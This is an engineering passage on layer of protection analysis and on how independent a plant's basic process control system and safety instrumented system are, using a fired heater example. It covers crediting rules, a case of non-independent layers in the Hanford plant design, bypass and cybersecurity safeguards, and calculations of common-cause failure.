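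An owner may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a BPCS protection layer. The 2003 text in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition said "below 10", so the revision changed little. The reason is again that a higher factor would fall in the SIL 1 range. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) notes that an owner who wants more credit must now follow the standard in managing the BPCS as well as in designing it. The chapter *Identifying Independent Protection Layers* in CCPS's 2001 textbook reports PFDs between 0.1 and 0.01 for a BPCS in the literature and industry, and adopts the more cautious 0.1, which is equivalent to a risk reduction factor of 10.

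Ten is also a maximum, and a plant has to justify claiming it. IEC guidance calls for reliability analysis or performance data, and for control over who can change the function. A protective function that nobody tests, or that any engineer can retune, may deserve no credit.

#### One BPCS layer or two

The 2016 edition added a limit on BPCS layers in one scenario. The analyst may credit one BPCS layer if a BPCS failure is the cause and two if it is not, so at most two items in the calculation can depend on the BPCS.

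Strict independence would allow only one BPCS layer, but Marszal says the committee considered this too restrictive. He supports the compromise with fault-tree calculations, in which two BPCS layers that share only a central processor can still reach a combined risk reduction factor of 100. Three such layers cannot reach 1,000, because failures of the shared processor become too large a part of the total. Sharing a processor reduces protection less than sharing a sensor or valve because processors fail much less often, by a factor of at least 100 according to *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024), a conference abstract.

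Engineers disagree about how much two credited layers may share. Marszal, writing on Kenexis, gives the rule of thumb that they may share only the processor, with separate sensors, input cards, output cards and output devices. Bridges and colleagues also require separate processors and would share only the backplane, the board the cards plug into. The 2003 IEC guidance is closer to the view of Bridges and colleagues. In its example, a flow loop causes the event and a pressure loop in the same BPCS provides the protection, with its own transmitter, controller and valve.

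The 2016 clause requires separation "to the extent that" sharing does not compromise the claimed risk reduction. A team that shares a processor therefore needs a calculation to support its claim, because LOPA's simple multiplication does not account for partly dependent layers. The team can avoid most of this work by using separate processors.

A second controller on hot standby does not count as a separate controller. The standby takes over only when the system detects that the primary has failed, so the primary stays in control after an undetected failure. The two also share a backplane, diagnostic software and the mechanism that switches between them. Hot standby keeps a plant running through many faults, so vendors sell it as redundancy. A safety logic solver with true redundancy runs its processors at the same time and compares their results before acting.

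### The heater with one credit too many

The flow controller, the tube-temperature alarm and the minimum-fire function, which turns down the fuel when flow drops, may all run on the heater's basic process control system. If the scenario starts with a flow controller failure, the plant can credit either the alarm or minimum fire, but not both. The alarm is the better choice because minimum fire normally uses the same flow sensor as the controller.

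A team that overlooks the rule and credits both layers will calculate that only 0.001 events a year reach the SIF and specify a PFD of 0.01. The table compares this mistake with two correct calculations, including one for a feed pump that fails 0.1 times a year.

| Cause | BPCS layers credited | Events reaching the SIF per year | Required PFD of the SIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow controller fails | Alarm | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.001 |
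| Flow controller fails | Alarm and minimum fire (not allowed) | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Feed pump fails | Alarm and minimum fire (allowed) | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.01 |

The mistake makes the SIF ten times less reliable than it should be. If minimum fire never works when the flow controller fails, the expected accident rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, ten times the target. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic won't find the mistake.

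The two required PFDs also fall exactly on the boundaries between SILs. A PFD of 0.001 is the best performance in the SIL 2 band, so a function ordered only as "SIL 2" could have a PFD up to ten times too high. The safety requirements specification should state the PFD itself. The Kenexis slides avoid the problem by crediting each SIL with the worst performance in its band. The correct calculation then gives SIL 3 and the mistaken one gives SIL 2.

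The second credit is valid when the pump fails, provided the pump is outside the BPCS. Marszal's example is a pump that someone starts with a switch in the field. If the BPCS sets the pump's speed, or an AI controller sets it through the BPCS, a control failure can stop the flow and the stricter limit applies.

The alarm and minimum fire must also have separate sensors and outputs. Their sensors are separate, since one measures tube temperature and the other flow, but they may share an output. Minimum fire nearly closes the fuel control valve, and an operator responding to the alarm may well use the same valve. If it has stuck open, both layers fail. To claim credit for both layers, the plant needs to give the operator another way to cut the heat, such as a hand-operated valve in the fuel line.

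### Adding the causes together

A heater can lose flow in more than one way, and the same SIF must handle them all. With the correct credits, 0.01 events a year reach the SIF from the flow controller and 0.001 from the pump. The total is 0.011 a year, so the required PFD is 0.00001 / 0.011, or about 0.0009. This is only slightly stricter than 0.001, but it moves the function from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

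The worksheet in the CCPS textbook covers one cause at a time, and many analysts design only for the worst one. Chambers (2020), who works for HSE, tests this practice in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, using a petrol tank that can overflow for five reasons, including a stuck level gauge, a delivery to the wrong tank and a valve that fails open. The target is one explosion in ten million years. Taken separately, four of the causes require a SIL 1 function and the fifth requires none. The worst cause alone requires a PFD of 0.0167, but all five together require 0.0046, which is SIL 2. A function designed for the worst cause alone would therefore allow explosions nearly four times as often as the target.

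Adding causes can also overstate the risk. The 2024 abstract warns that the total may become unrealistic where many BPCS loops can cause the same accident, and suggests relaxing the rule when the loops share a logic solver. But by the abstract's figures, the logic solver accounts for only about one in a hundred loop failures, so counting it several times barely changes the total. A stronger reason for caution is that each loop is already assigned a pessimistic failure rate of 0.1 a year. Ten loops would therefore produce one demand every year, which few plants see in practice. In such cases, a team can replace the assumed rates with a fault tree and better data, within the limit that IEC 61511 sets for a BPCS.

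### Layers that could start the accident at Hanford

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2011) is a US federal body that oversees safety at the Department of Energy's defence nuclear sites. In a letter of 5 May 2011, it reported finding protection layers that were not independent in the design of the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant at Hanford in Washington State. Bechtel National was designing the plant to turn radioactive waste into glass. Bechtel used a simpler method related to LOPA, from the American standard of 1996. It counted the protection layers in a matrix, and each one reduced the required reliability of the SIS by a factor of ten.

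One hazard involved a precipitator that cleans the gas from the glass melter. Water periodically flushes the precipitator, and too much would flood it, block the gas path and release gas from the melter. The hazard required a total risk reduction factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Bechtel credited two layers besides the SIS. One was a ventilation system around the melter. The other measured the water level and closed a valve in the flush line, with an alarm for an operator to shut off a second water supply by hand. These credits reduced the SIS requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 1.

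The board's staff pointed out that the flush valve could stick open, or the BPCS could fail and leave it open. Either fault would start the flood and disable the layer meant to stop it. For a flood that starts this way, only the ventilation credit remains, and by the same arithmetic a SIL 2 function would be needed.

The second hazard was a steam leak in a room containing safety-related electronics. Bechtel counted a BPCS interlock, which had its own isolation valve, as a protection layer, and this reduced the SIS requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 2. That valve also regulated the steam pressure, so its failure could overpressurise the pipes downstream and cause the leak. A mechanical failure of either this valve or the SIS isolation valve could also release steam into the room. If the pipe broke upstream of the SIS valve, closing that valve would not stop the leak.

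Bechtel's procedure already required every credited layer to be independent of the cause. Bechtel's representatives accepted the finding during the staff's visit and agreed to investigate. The hazard team had described the causes too vaguely to notice the conflict. For a broken steam line, for example, it listed "corrosion, fatigue, seismic event or other initiator." An analyst who lists the specific parts that can fail is much more likely to notice when one of them is also credited as protection.

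The board was even more concerned about what would happen once the plant was running. Bechtel had not included the credited layers in the safety basis, the set of documents that defines the conditions for safe operation. Staff could therefore have kept the plant running with one of these layers out of service, even though the SIS was adequate only if that layer worked. Bechtel had also taken the factor of 10 for its BPCS layers from a note in a technical report without applying the report's conditions for using it.

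### Criticism from the method's originators

Bridges has criticized LOPA practice in print since 2009, and he and Dowell wrote a joint critique in 2015. In their 2026 paper, they say users seldom break the independence rule, "at least not intentionally". The HSE review found more problems with independence than this suggests, although layers may be independent even when a study fails to demonstrate it. One violation Bridges and Dowell have seen is an analyst splitting a single SIF into two. A system with two sensors, one logic solver and two valves becomes two functions on paper, each with one sensor and one valve. Multiplying their PFDs gives an impressive result but leaves out the shared logic solver.

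They are more worried about numbers that analysts copy from lists. The 2001 textbook chapter gives published PFDs for relief valves that range from 0.1 to 0.00001. A plant's own maintenance often matters more than the device. Several companies found that their relief valves had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02, but the chance that someone had left a nearby isolation valve closed, which makes the relief valve useless, was 0.01 to 0.04, even though tags marked the isolation valve as sealed open. CCPS's later guidelines therefore set the PFD of a relief valve with such an isolation valve at 0.1 until the site proves that it leaves the isolation valve closed less often or installs something more reliable than tags.

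Bridges and colleagues find the same gap in SIFs. The usual SIL calculation covers the instruments but not the chance that someone forgets to remove a bypass or miscalibrates several sensors in the same way. They argue that a function calculated at SIL 3 may perform at SIL 1 once these errors are included. For the heater, this would mean a PFD no better than 0.01, where the design requires 0.001.

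Some analysts reach the target by including *conditional modifiers*, such as the probability that a release ignites or that someone is nearby. These can be legitimate, but Bridges and colleagues have seen people use them to "cook" a result that was too high, and recommend leaving them out. They also reject most uses of "time at risk", a factor that reduces the frequency of a cause because the hazard exists for only part of the year. Their objection is that equipment can fail during the safe period and still be broken when the dangerous one begins. Chambers uses the factor in his tank example, provided the site can show that the equipment was working when the transfer started. They disagree mostly about whether sites can be trusted to make that check.

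#### Can anyone calculate one accident in 100,000 years?

Bridges and Dowell say that most figures in a LOPA are uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The errors may not cancel, because the same managers, technicians and procedures affect every layer on a site. They consider any calculated risk below 0.0001 a year meaningless, since mistakes by people who affect all the layers will probably outweigh every other source of risk.

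They support this with the record of nuclear power. They say licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. They count five published meltdowns, and three that they say were never made public, in about 9,000 reactor-years. The five published meltdowns alone give a rate of about 0.0006 per reactor-year, hundreds of times the prediction. The comparison is rough because it pools reactors of very different designs, some of which no American regulator ever licensed, and because readers cannot check the three unpublished cases. It is still a reasonable warning about multiplying small probabilities that nobody has been able to test.

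The heater's target of 0.00001 a year is below their threshold. They advise engineers to distrust the absolute numbers but believe comparisons between alternatives. On that view, nobody can promise that the heater will burst a tube only once in 100,000 years, but an engineer can say with some confidence that a design with a valid second layer is safer than one whose second layer depends on the failed controller.

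#### How widely to use LOPA

LOPA's originators expected analysts to use it on 1 to 5 percent of the scenarios from a hazard analysis, mainly those too confusing for the team to judge. Some companies now use it on every scenario. Bridges and colleagues say this tires the team and takes time away from finding hazards. It also produces unnecessary SIFs, whose spurious trips force extra restarts, and restarting a plant is hazardous.

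After Buncefield, a joint task group of British regulators and fuel companies recommended LOPA for overfill protection at fuel storage sites because the group wanted a consistent way to set SILs. Chambers and colleagues found serious faults in the studies that followed, but they called for better training, better data and *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst varies the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. Only one of the 15 studies had included this analysis.

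Bridges and colleagues agree that LOPA gives more consistent decisions when a team has little experience, and that overusing it has taught companies to maintain their protections. But they ask why anyone would trust a team to find the hazards if it cannot judge the risks. The 2005 Buncefield explosion lends some support to this objection. Before it, they argue, most analysts would have expected spilled petrol to burn in a pool, not to cause a massive explosion. A LOPA of the tank would have started from the wrong consequence, and the analysts would probably have dismissed the protections that such tanks have now as excessive.

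## Choosing how far to separate the two systems

A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) treats the safety instrumented system (SIS) as a separate layer. Whether it is separate in the finished plant depends on many smaller decisions about equipment, cabling and staff, and few plants separate everything. Even if the heater's trip has its own flow sensor and fuel valves, it may share a power supply with the control system, or one technician may calibrate both systems' sensors with the same faulty instrument.

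### What the two systems can share

Systems with separate sensors, valves, logic solvers and wiring can still share much else. Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues (2021), in *ICT Security and Independence*, studied Norwegian offshore installations for the country's petroleum regulator. They list firewalls, operator screens, configuration tools, clocks and domain controllers (the servers that check who may log in) among the components that control and safety systems now commonly share. For the heater, the main choices are these:

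| Part | What one fault can do if both systems share it | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Flow sensor | A false high reading makes the BPCS cut the feed and hides the loss of flow from the SIS | One sensor for each system |
| Process connection | A plugged pipe freezes both readings | Separate connections, well apart |
| Wiring | A damaged cable or a wrong disconnection affects both | Separate cables and junction boxes |
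| Input and output cards | A failed card gives both systems false signals | Dedicated SIS cards, ideally in their own rack |
| Processor | A software fault stops control and disables the trip | A separate logic solver |
| Network | A failed switch or a flood of traffic cuts off both | Separate networks, or a trip that needs no network |
| Power | A surge damages both | Separate supplies |
| Engineering workstation | One bad download or one intruder alters both programs | A dedicated SIS workstation |
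| Operator screen | The operator loses sight of both, or a false command reaches the SIS | A separate SIS panel or screen |
| Fuel valve | A valve stuck open overheats the tubes and defeats the trip | Separate shut-off valves |
| Designers and technicians | One misunderstanding ends up in both systems | Separate teams, documents and test procedures |

After deciding to separate a part, the designer has to choose between using the same technology in both systems, which IEC guidance calls identical separation, and using different technologies, which it calls diverse separation. Two flow transmitters of the same model share any design fault, but technicians who know the model make fewer mistakes with it. Under the guidance, identical separation is acceptable up to SIL 3 if the designer looks for common causes of failure and reduces them, while diversity is especially important at SIL 3 and SIL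 4. The guidance's support for diversity is weakest when it means installing equipment that nobody on the site has used before.

Some links between the two systems don't appear on a drawing of the trip. Onshus and colleagues sort dependencies into four kinds, which a designer can use as a checklist. One system may need the other in order to work, as a pump needs cooling water. A failure may spread from one system to the other. The two may share a component or software. They may also be in the same place, where the same fire or maintenance crew could affect both.

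A plant separating the two systems can easily overlook the computer that configures their instruments. Modern sensors and valves accept configuration commands over their signal wires, so a plant can manage them from a central computer that plays no part in control or in the trip. *Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report* (Tinnel and Lindqvist, 2021) describes tests on a sample of such equipment for the US Department of Homeland Security and a group of oil and gas companies. In all four assessments, the testers found weaknesses that could let an intruder who controlled that computer change the settings of safety instruments. Only a physical write-protect switch on the instrument fully prevented this, and just 33 percent of the sampled devices had one. A plant that buys separate flow sensors for the heater's BPCS and SIS can therefore still leave both open to changes from the same computer.

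### Four architectures

The 61508 Association groups the ways of connecting the two logic solvers into four architectures: air-gapped, interfaced, integrated and common. All four are available with third-party certification to IEC 61508, so a plant can't choose between them on certification alone.

In an *air-gapped* design, each system has its own logic solver, input and output cards, network, workstation and engineering software, often from a different supplier. No data passes between them. A fault in the BPCS can reach the SIS only through something outside the electronics, such as the process itself, a shared power feed or a technician who works on both. The logic solvers are clearly separate, so the designer needs little extra proof of that, but still has to check the field devices and utilities. Operators need a separate panel to see what the SIS is doing, and the BPCS cannot compare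 its flow reading with the SIS's. The association describes the air gap as a legacy concept.

An *interfaced* design keeps all of that separation and adds one data link, typically a simple serial connection that cannot pass messages on to other networks. A BPCS fault can reach the SIS through this link as a wrong value, a wrong command or a loss of communication, so the extra evidence this design needs concerns the link. In *What are Considerations in Combining Process Control and Safety Systems*, McMillan collects answers from several automation engineers. One of them, Hunter Vegas, asks what the safety processor does when communication stops. It might keep using the last good value, read zero or trip the plant. He argues that two separate systems have few, well-defined paths between them, so an engineer can work out the answer.

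An *integrated* design puts both logic solvers on a common network. They remain physically separate and have their own input and output cards, but they often come from one product family, and many plants program both from a single workstation. A network fault, a flaw in shared hardware or a bug in the engineering tool can therefore affect both systems. The manufacturer's certificate covers the measures against shared hardware and software faults, but not the plant's own staff. The association is more concerned about the staff, because one contractor often engineers both systems. It wants separate SIS documents and test procedures, preferably separate design teams, and an assessor who checks that these were independent.

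In a *common* design, one logic solver handles both control and safety. Some products use separate and different processors for the two, while others run both programs on the same processor. The input and output cards may also share a rack. If the controller stops, its outputs lose power and the heater trips. A fault that leaves the outputs powered while the program runs incorrectly is far more dangerous, because control and protection then fail together.

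Manufacturers try to prevent this inside the controller. In *Providing independent layers of protection with integrated safety systems*, published by the manufacturer ABB, Duran and Johnson describe a memory management unit that divides memory into partitions. While the processor runs the control program, it can reach only the control partition. They also describe running the same function in parallel on a microprocessor and a programmable logic chip. Different teams develop the two versions with different tools.

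Proving independence takes the most work in a common design. The plant has to follow the product's safety manual. Nicholas Sands, another of McMillan's engineers, warns that the manual may restrict the types of card, where they go and the software functions programmers can use, with different rules for each SIL. Maintenance staff can't simply lock the SIS cabinet, because it also holds the BPCS. The 61508 Association suggests separate racks for the two sets of cards where the product allows it, and wrote *Combined BPCS and SIS Systems* (2015) to help owners demonstrate independence.

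### The signals that cross the boundary

In every architecture except the air gap, the SIS can send the BPCS status information such as sensor readings, detected faults, active bypasses and trips. IEC guidance allows the BPCS to display this information if doing so cannot compromise a safety function, for example because the BPCS has read-only access. If an operator has to act on the information as part of a safety function, the SIS must also display it through its own equipment. The plant should have a plan for an orderly shutdown if every screen fails.

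Besides bypass and reset commands, the BPCS in a batch plant may send the SIS the current process step, because a high temperature can be harmless in one step and dangerous in the next.

On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal explains how a cosmic ray could create a bypass that nobody requested by flipping a single bit in a computer's memory. A good safety controller checks its memory on every cycle and corrects such errors, but an ordinary BPCS doesn't. If the flipped bit represents a bypass of the heater's flow sensor, the link copies the false bypass into the SIS, which disables the low-flow trip.

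#### Confirming a command

Modern integrated systems guard against this with an exchange of three messages:

1. The BPCS asks the SIS to bypass the flow sensor.
2. The SIS sends the request back and asks for confirmation.
3. The BPCS confirms, and only then does the SIS activate the bypass.

A single corrupted bit cannot complete this sequence. An "are you sure?" window gives much weaker protection because it checks only the operator's intention, not the data that reaches the SIS. Owners of older or general-purpose equipment have to program the exchange themselves in the BPCS, the SIS and the screen software.

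Confirmation does not catch a command that is wrong from the start. Marszal gives the example of a reactor that needs a minimum flow of diluent to keep a reactive mixture from decomposing violently. The minimum changes with each recipe, so the BPCS sends it to the SIS. If somebody types the wrong number, the two systems will confirm the wrong number. He suggests storing the recipes in the SIS as well, so that it can compare the number it receives with its own.

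#### A hardwired switch

Kenexis' *Bypass Safety Instrumented Functions* recommends a key switch wired directly to the SIS. When the switch is in its normal position, the SIS ignores every bypass request from the screen. On the podcast, Marszal is less enthusiastic about these switches because he has seen plants where somebody turned the switch to "enable" during commissioning in 1985 and nobody has turned it back. A spring that returns the switch to normal is better, but someone can still hold the switch at "enable" with a paperweight.

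Unlike the three messages, the switch can remove a bypass after the link fails. Operators can no longer cancel the bypass from the screen, but they can turn the key to normal. Without a switch, the programmer would have to make the SIS drop all bypasses whenever the link fails, which could trip the plant if a bypassed sensor were out of service. A plant that can afford both safeguards has good reason to install both.

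#### Limits on what the BPCS can write, and for how long

The designer can allow the BPCS to write only a short list of variables in the SIS. IEC 61511 prohibits changes to the SIS program from the operator's screen, and Marszal includes trip limits in that ban. Kenexis normally allows bypasses on SIS inputs but not on outputs. On the heater, bypassing one flow sensor disables one measurement, but bypassing the fuel valves would disable almost every trip. IEC 61511 also requires the alarms and the manual shutdown to keep working during a bypass.

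Time limits on bypasses are more contentious. IEC 61511 suggests that designers consider enforcing limits on how long each bypass lasts and how many are active at once. Kenexis says the obvious basis for the duration is the repair time or test interval already assumed in the reliability calculation. Marszal advises against enforcing it by shutting down the plant automatically after, say, 24 hours, because he says this would make the engineer who programmed it deeply unpopular on site. He prefers to enforce the limit through supervision. That is reasonable as long as somebody reviews the list of active bypasses, but judging by the 1985 switches, plants can't assume that somebody will.

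A dedicated SIS screen in the shift supervisor's office makes supervision easier. Marszal says on another Kenexis episode that these screens are becoming more common. Operators can still see the SIS status at their own desks, but they have to go to the supervisor to bypass anything, and the computer records who made each bypass.

Designers can also remove the need for some bypasses. For example, a low-flow trip prevents a pump from starting normally, because there is no flow until the pump runs. Operators traditionally bypassed the trip, started the pump and then had to remember to cancel the bypass. Marszal recommends that the SIS suspend its own low-flow trip after stopping the pump, so that operators can restart the pump. After the restart, the SIS restores the trip once the flow has stayed above the limit for a set time. If the flow hasn't risen after 30 or 40 seconds, the SIS stops the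 pump again.

#### Trips that depend on a link

A trip should preferably not depend on any outside message. Marszal remembers a refinery that filled a tank at its wharf from a pump half a kilometre away. To save the cost of a cable, the company had the control system make a telephone call when the tank was nearly full, and the call triggered the shutdown system to stop the pump. If the line had failed, the pump would have kept running. When a trip does depend on a link, the shutdown system has to monitor that link and act on its loss before the hazard can develop. For a large tank, it has a few minutes to act, so it need not stop the pump over one lost packet of data.

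### Security zones and the engineering workstation

An engineering workstation can do much more to an SIS than an operator's screen can, because it loads new programs into the logic solver and can force an input or output to a chosen state. IEC 61511 requires that a workstation failure not affect any safety function, and notes that this may mean disconnecting the workstation during normal operation. Marszal says on another Kenexis episode that owners widely ignore this. The safety manuals of several well-known SIL 2 controllers forbid leaving the workstation connected while the process runs, and owners often find this out only after buying and programming the controller.

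Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks new programs when it is in the "run" position. Someone has to go to the controller to turn the switch, which is easy in a small plant. But Marszal describes gas fields where the controller may be an hour's drive away and the gas contains 10 to 20 percent hydrogen sulfide, which is immediately dangerous at 100 parts per million. Companies there increasingly consider the journey a greater risk than a cyberattack, and protect the workstation in other ways.

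IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, provides a framework for deciding how far to separate the two systems. It divides a plant into *zones*, which group equipment by how critical it is, and *conduits*, the controlled connections between them. The owner assesses the risk and gives each zone a security level from 1 to 4, which determines how strict the requirements are in seven areas, including who can log in and how far the zone restricts the flow of data. Onshus and colleagues consider restricted data flow the area most closely connected with independence. They expect systems that meet strict IEC 62443 requirements to be considerably more independent, but note that the series does not require full isolation.

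NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, divides the safety instrumented system (SIS) and the equipment around it into three zones, which the manufacturer Emerson describes in *Sustainable cybersecurity architecture for safety instrumented systems*. The core SIS contains everything needed to carry out a trip: sensors, logic solver, input and output components, and final elements. The extended SIS contains supporting equipment such as the engineering workstation. The third zone contains the basic process control system (BPCS) and the other peripherals.

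A shared workstation doesn't fit this scheme because it belongs to both the extended SIS and the BPCS. Sands says plants often overlook the problem and leave the combined workstation in the less secure control zone. The firewall around the SIS then has to let the workstation's traffic through, including changes to the trip program. An intruder who takes over the workstation would look like an authorised engineer. The 2017 attack on a safety controller in the Middle East went through its engineering workstation. Passwords on the SIS program reduce the risk, but a dedicated SIS workstation removes this route. In a common architecture, the BPCS and SIS share a zone even if they have separate workstations.

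Zoning can also put the strongest protection in the wrong place. Onshus and colleagues cite the Norwegian offshore standard NORSOK I-002, which sets level 4 for access to the facility but only level 1 for the zone containing the SIS. This relies on keeping intruders out, but more people are inside the outer barrier as companies reduce offshore crews and give more outside specialists remote access. They recommend that the industry consider a higher level for the SIS zone.

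A *data diode*, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, is a stronger barrier than a firewall. It lets the BPCS display SIS data but not send anything back over the same link. But the SIS eventually needs updates, and Onshus and colleagues report that many plants open another connection for them, which removes this protection. A plant that wants to keep it needs a local panel for bypasses and resets, and has to send someone to the equipment for every change.

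More recent guidance treats security as work that continues for the life of the plant. In August 2024, ISA published a new edition of *Cybersecurity Related to the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (2017), its technical report on combining security work with safety work. In December 2025, it published another report on protecting industrial control systems throughout their lives, according to Automation World's *ISA Releases New Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Control Systems Protection* (2025). The British guide *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists as a questionable assumption the idea that defending the network is enough to make safety functions resilient. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has had guidance for its inspectors since 2017, described on its page *Cyber security*.

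### The argument over integration

The strongest claims for combining the systems come from companies that sell combined products and from Dow Chemical, which has used them for decades. Duran and Johnson wrote their paper for ABB, and Johnson supplied the information about Dow. They argue that a single platform needs fewer links between systems and gives operators one interface to learn, programmers one language and technicians one set of equipment to maintain. Because the SIS can follow what the BPCS is doing, its trip limits can change automatically during start-up, so operators have less reason to bypass them.

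Duran and Johnson present integration mainly as a defence against human error, and cite figures from the Health and Safety Executive on why safety systems fail. Inadequate specification accounts for 44 percent of failures, changes after commissioning for 20 percent, design and implementation for 15 percent, operation and maintenance for 15 percent, and installation and commissioning for 6 percent. These figures give integration only modest support. Putting both systems on one platform does not correct a wrong trip limit in the specification. Simpler equipment may prevent some mistakes during later changes, but a combined platform also brings everyday changes to the BPCS much closer to the shutdown logic.

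Dow has run control and safety on its own combined platform since the mid-1990s, in hundreds of installations, and began using ABB's in the early 2000s. One plant in Michigan handles toxic chemicals and has a gas-fired curing oven, with about 75 safety functions at SIL 1 and SIL 2. The oven has two temperature sensors, and the fuel controller and the high-temperature trip each use both. Conventional practice would give one to each system. Sharing gives each system a spare sensor, but a fault that affects both sensors can cause overheating and also prevent the trip. Dow uses fault trees to decide how often to test the sensors. At a European polyurethane plant with more than 100 safety loops, about a quarter of the loops share sensors with the BPCS.

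Dow's record shows that a large company with strict procedures can operate combined systems for many years. Duran and Johnson say that combining the systems has made Dow's plants safer, but they give no accident or failure rates to compare with those of plants that keep the systems separate. They also say that a combined platform needs a strong operating discipline programme. A smaller company may find that harder to sustain than a separate shutdown system.

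In September 2024, Rockwell Automation launched Logix SIS, a common platform for control and safety that uses the company's ordinary control hardware and programming software and is certified for SIL 2 and SIL 3. In Control Global's *Logix SIS integrates basic control and process safety* (2024), Rockwell's managers claim that it reduces engineering time and lets users set up safety functions with a checkbox instead of writing their own code. Less custom code should mean fewer programming mistakes. One manager says that rules such as IEC 61508 have "relaxed slightly" in recent years. But the current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and still requires the control system to be independent of the safety systems. IEC's guidance for process plants had already accepted shared equipment, under certain conditions, in 2003.

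McMillan's engineers mostly oppose putting both functions in one controller. Bart Propst accepts that a single controller costs less, makes it easier to share devices and needs only one programming interface. He still recommends against it, because independence is harder to document and the same people can make the same mistake in both systems. He writes that human error "scares me the most". Vegas doubts that buyers can check a manufacturer's claims about the controller's internal barriers. He would ask whether the two functions share a backplane, power supply or network component, and whether one faulty software update could affect both.

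Len Laskowski says that in 48 years he has not seen anyone attempt a combined system outside specialised uses such as compressor control. Dow has hundreds of combined installations, so the technology allows them, and Laskowski's experience reflects the plants he has worked with. He also expects the extra safety paperwork for a combined system to cost more than a second system. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* reports that designers who do the analysis needed to justify a combined design usually end up separating the systems completely.

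Even the critics make exceptions for turbines and compressors. These machines need such a fast response that engineers often put control and protection in the same safety-rated controller, using designs proven on that type of machine. A fired heater changes much more slowly and doesn't need such a fast response.

For most heaters, the integrated architecture with a dedicated SIS workstation is easier to justify. Operators get a single screen and technicians a familiar product family, while the trip keeps its own logic solver, sensors, valves and security zone. A common controller saves some hardware and wiring, but the owner then has to rely on barriers inside the product that only its manufacturer and certifier have examined closely. Owners still need to check that physically separate systems are independent. Onshus and colleagues found that the Norwegian installations normally had separate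 control and safety systems, but found no supplier documents demonstrating their independence.

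## Calculating what a shared failure costs

Without evidence that the control and shutdown systems are independent, an engineer has to allow for some failures that disable both at once. Layer-of-protection analysis handles only the two extremes. It multiplies the layers' failure probabilities if they are fully independent, and gives a layer no credit if the initiating cause also disables it. A heater whose control and shutdown systems share a network, a workstation or a maintenance crew is between these extremes, so the calculation needs a figure for how often both systems fail at once.

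### The joint-failure fraction

That figure is the *joint-failure fraction*, c, the share of dangerous control failures that also disable the shutdown system. Suppose the heater's control system fails dangerously r times a year, and its trip has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of P. The control failures fall into two groups:

1. A fraction c of them disable the trip as well. Each of these causes an accident, so they add r × c accidents a year.
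2. The rest, a fraction 1 − c, meet a trip in its usual condition, which fails with probability P. They add r × (1 − c) × P accidents a year.

The sum is the accident frequency, h:

h = r[(1 − c)P + c]

If r is 0.1 a year, P is 0.001 and c is 0.01, then:

h = 0.1 × (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01) = 0.1 × 0.01099 ≈ 0.0011 a year

With full independence, the heater would have an accident once in 10,000 years. With these figures, it has one about every 910 years. The real risk reduction, r divided by h, is 91, not 1,000. Only one control failure in a hundred also disables the trip, but each of those causes an accident, whereas the trip stops 999 of every 1,000 others.

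Making the trip more reliable hardly helps here. Reducing P tenfold to 0.0001 raises the risk reduction only from 91 to 99. Even with a perfect trip (P = 0), h would equal r × c and the risk reduction would be 1/c, which is 100 in this example. The table shows the effect of this ceiling for other values.

| PFD of the trip (P) | Risk reduction if c = 0 | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
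| 0.01 | 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |

The formula also shows how small c has to be. The LOPA for the heater required a PFD of 0.001 when the flow controller fails. If the plant buys a trip with a PFD of 0.0005, c can be at most about 0.0005. That is one joint failure in every 2,000 dangerous control failures, and one heater would take 20,000 years to have 2,000 dangerous control failures.

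The formula covers only demands that start with a control failure. A feed pump outside the BPCS that fails 0.1 times a year adds the usual 0.1 × P. The operator's tube-temperature alarm, with a PFD of 0.1, would reduce h to 0.00011 a year, still eleven times the target of 0.00001. That reduction applies to the joint failures only if the alarm still works after the fault that disabled control and the trip.

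For shared hardware, an analyst can estimate c from a parts list by dividing the dangerous failure rate of the shared parts by r. That failure rate equals r × c, which IEC guidance adds separately to the hazard rate. Estimating c is harder for shared software, tools and technicians, because no parts list gives their failure rates.

### The beta-factor model

Shared failures can also occur inside the SIS when two devices do the same job. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes the widely used *beta-factor model*, which splits a device's failure rate, λ, into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ. If β is 5 percent, one in twenty of a sensor's failures also disables its partner.

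Suppose the heater has two flow sensors and either can trip it. Each has 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour that it does not report itself, technicians test both once a year, and beta is 5 percent. The PFD of the pair takes five steps:

1. A year has 8,760 hours, so λT = 0.000001 × 8,760 = 0.00876. This is approximately the chance that a given sensor fails during the year.
2. A failure can happen at any time and lasts until the next test, so on average half the year is at risk. For one sensor alone, Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, give the PFD as λT/2, which is 0.00438.
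3. At a time t after the test, the chance that both sensors have failed independently is about (λt)². Its average over the year is (λT)²/3 = 0.0000256.
4. A common cause disables both sensors at once, so for such failures the pair behaves like one device with a failure rate of βλ. Its PFD is βλT/2 = 0.05 × 0.00438 = 0.000219.
5. The total is 0.0000256 + 0.000219, or about 0.00024.

Common cause failures account for about 90 percent of the total. This two-term formula comes from Kenexis' *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2017). A more exact version multiplies the independent term by (1 − β)², which changes the total by about 1 percent.

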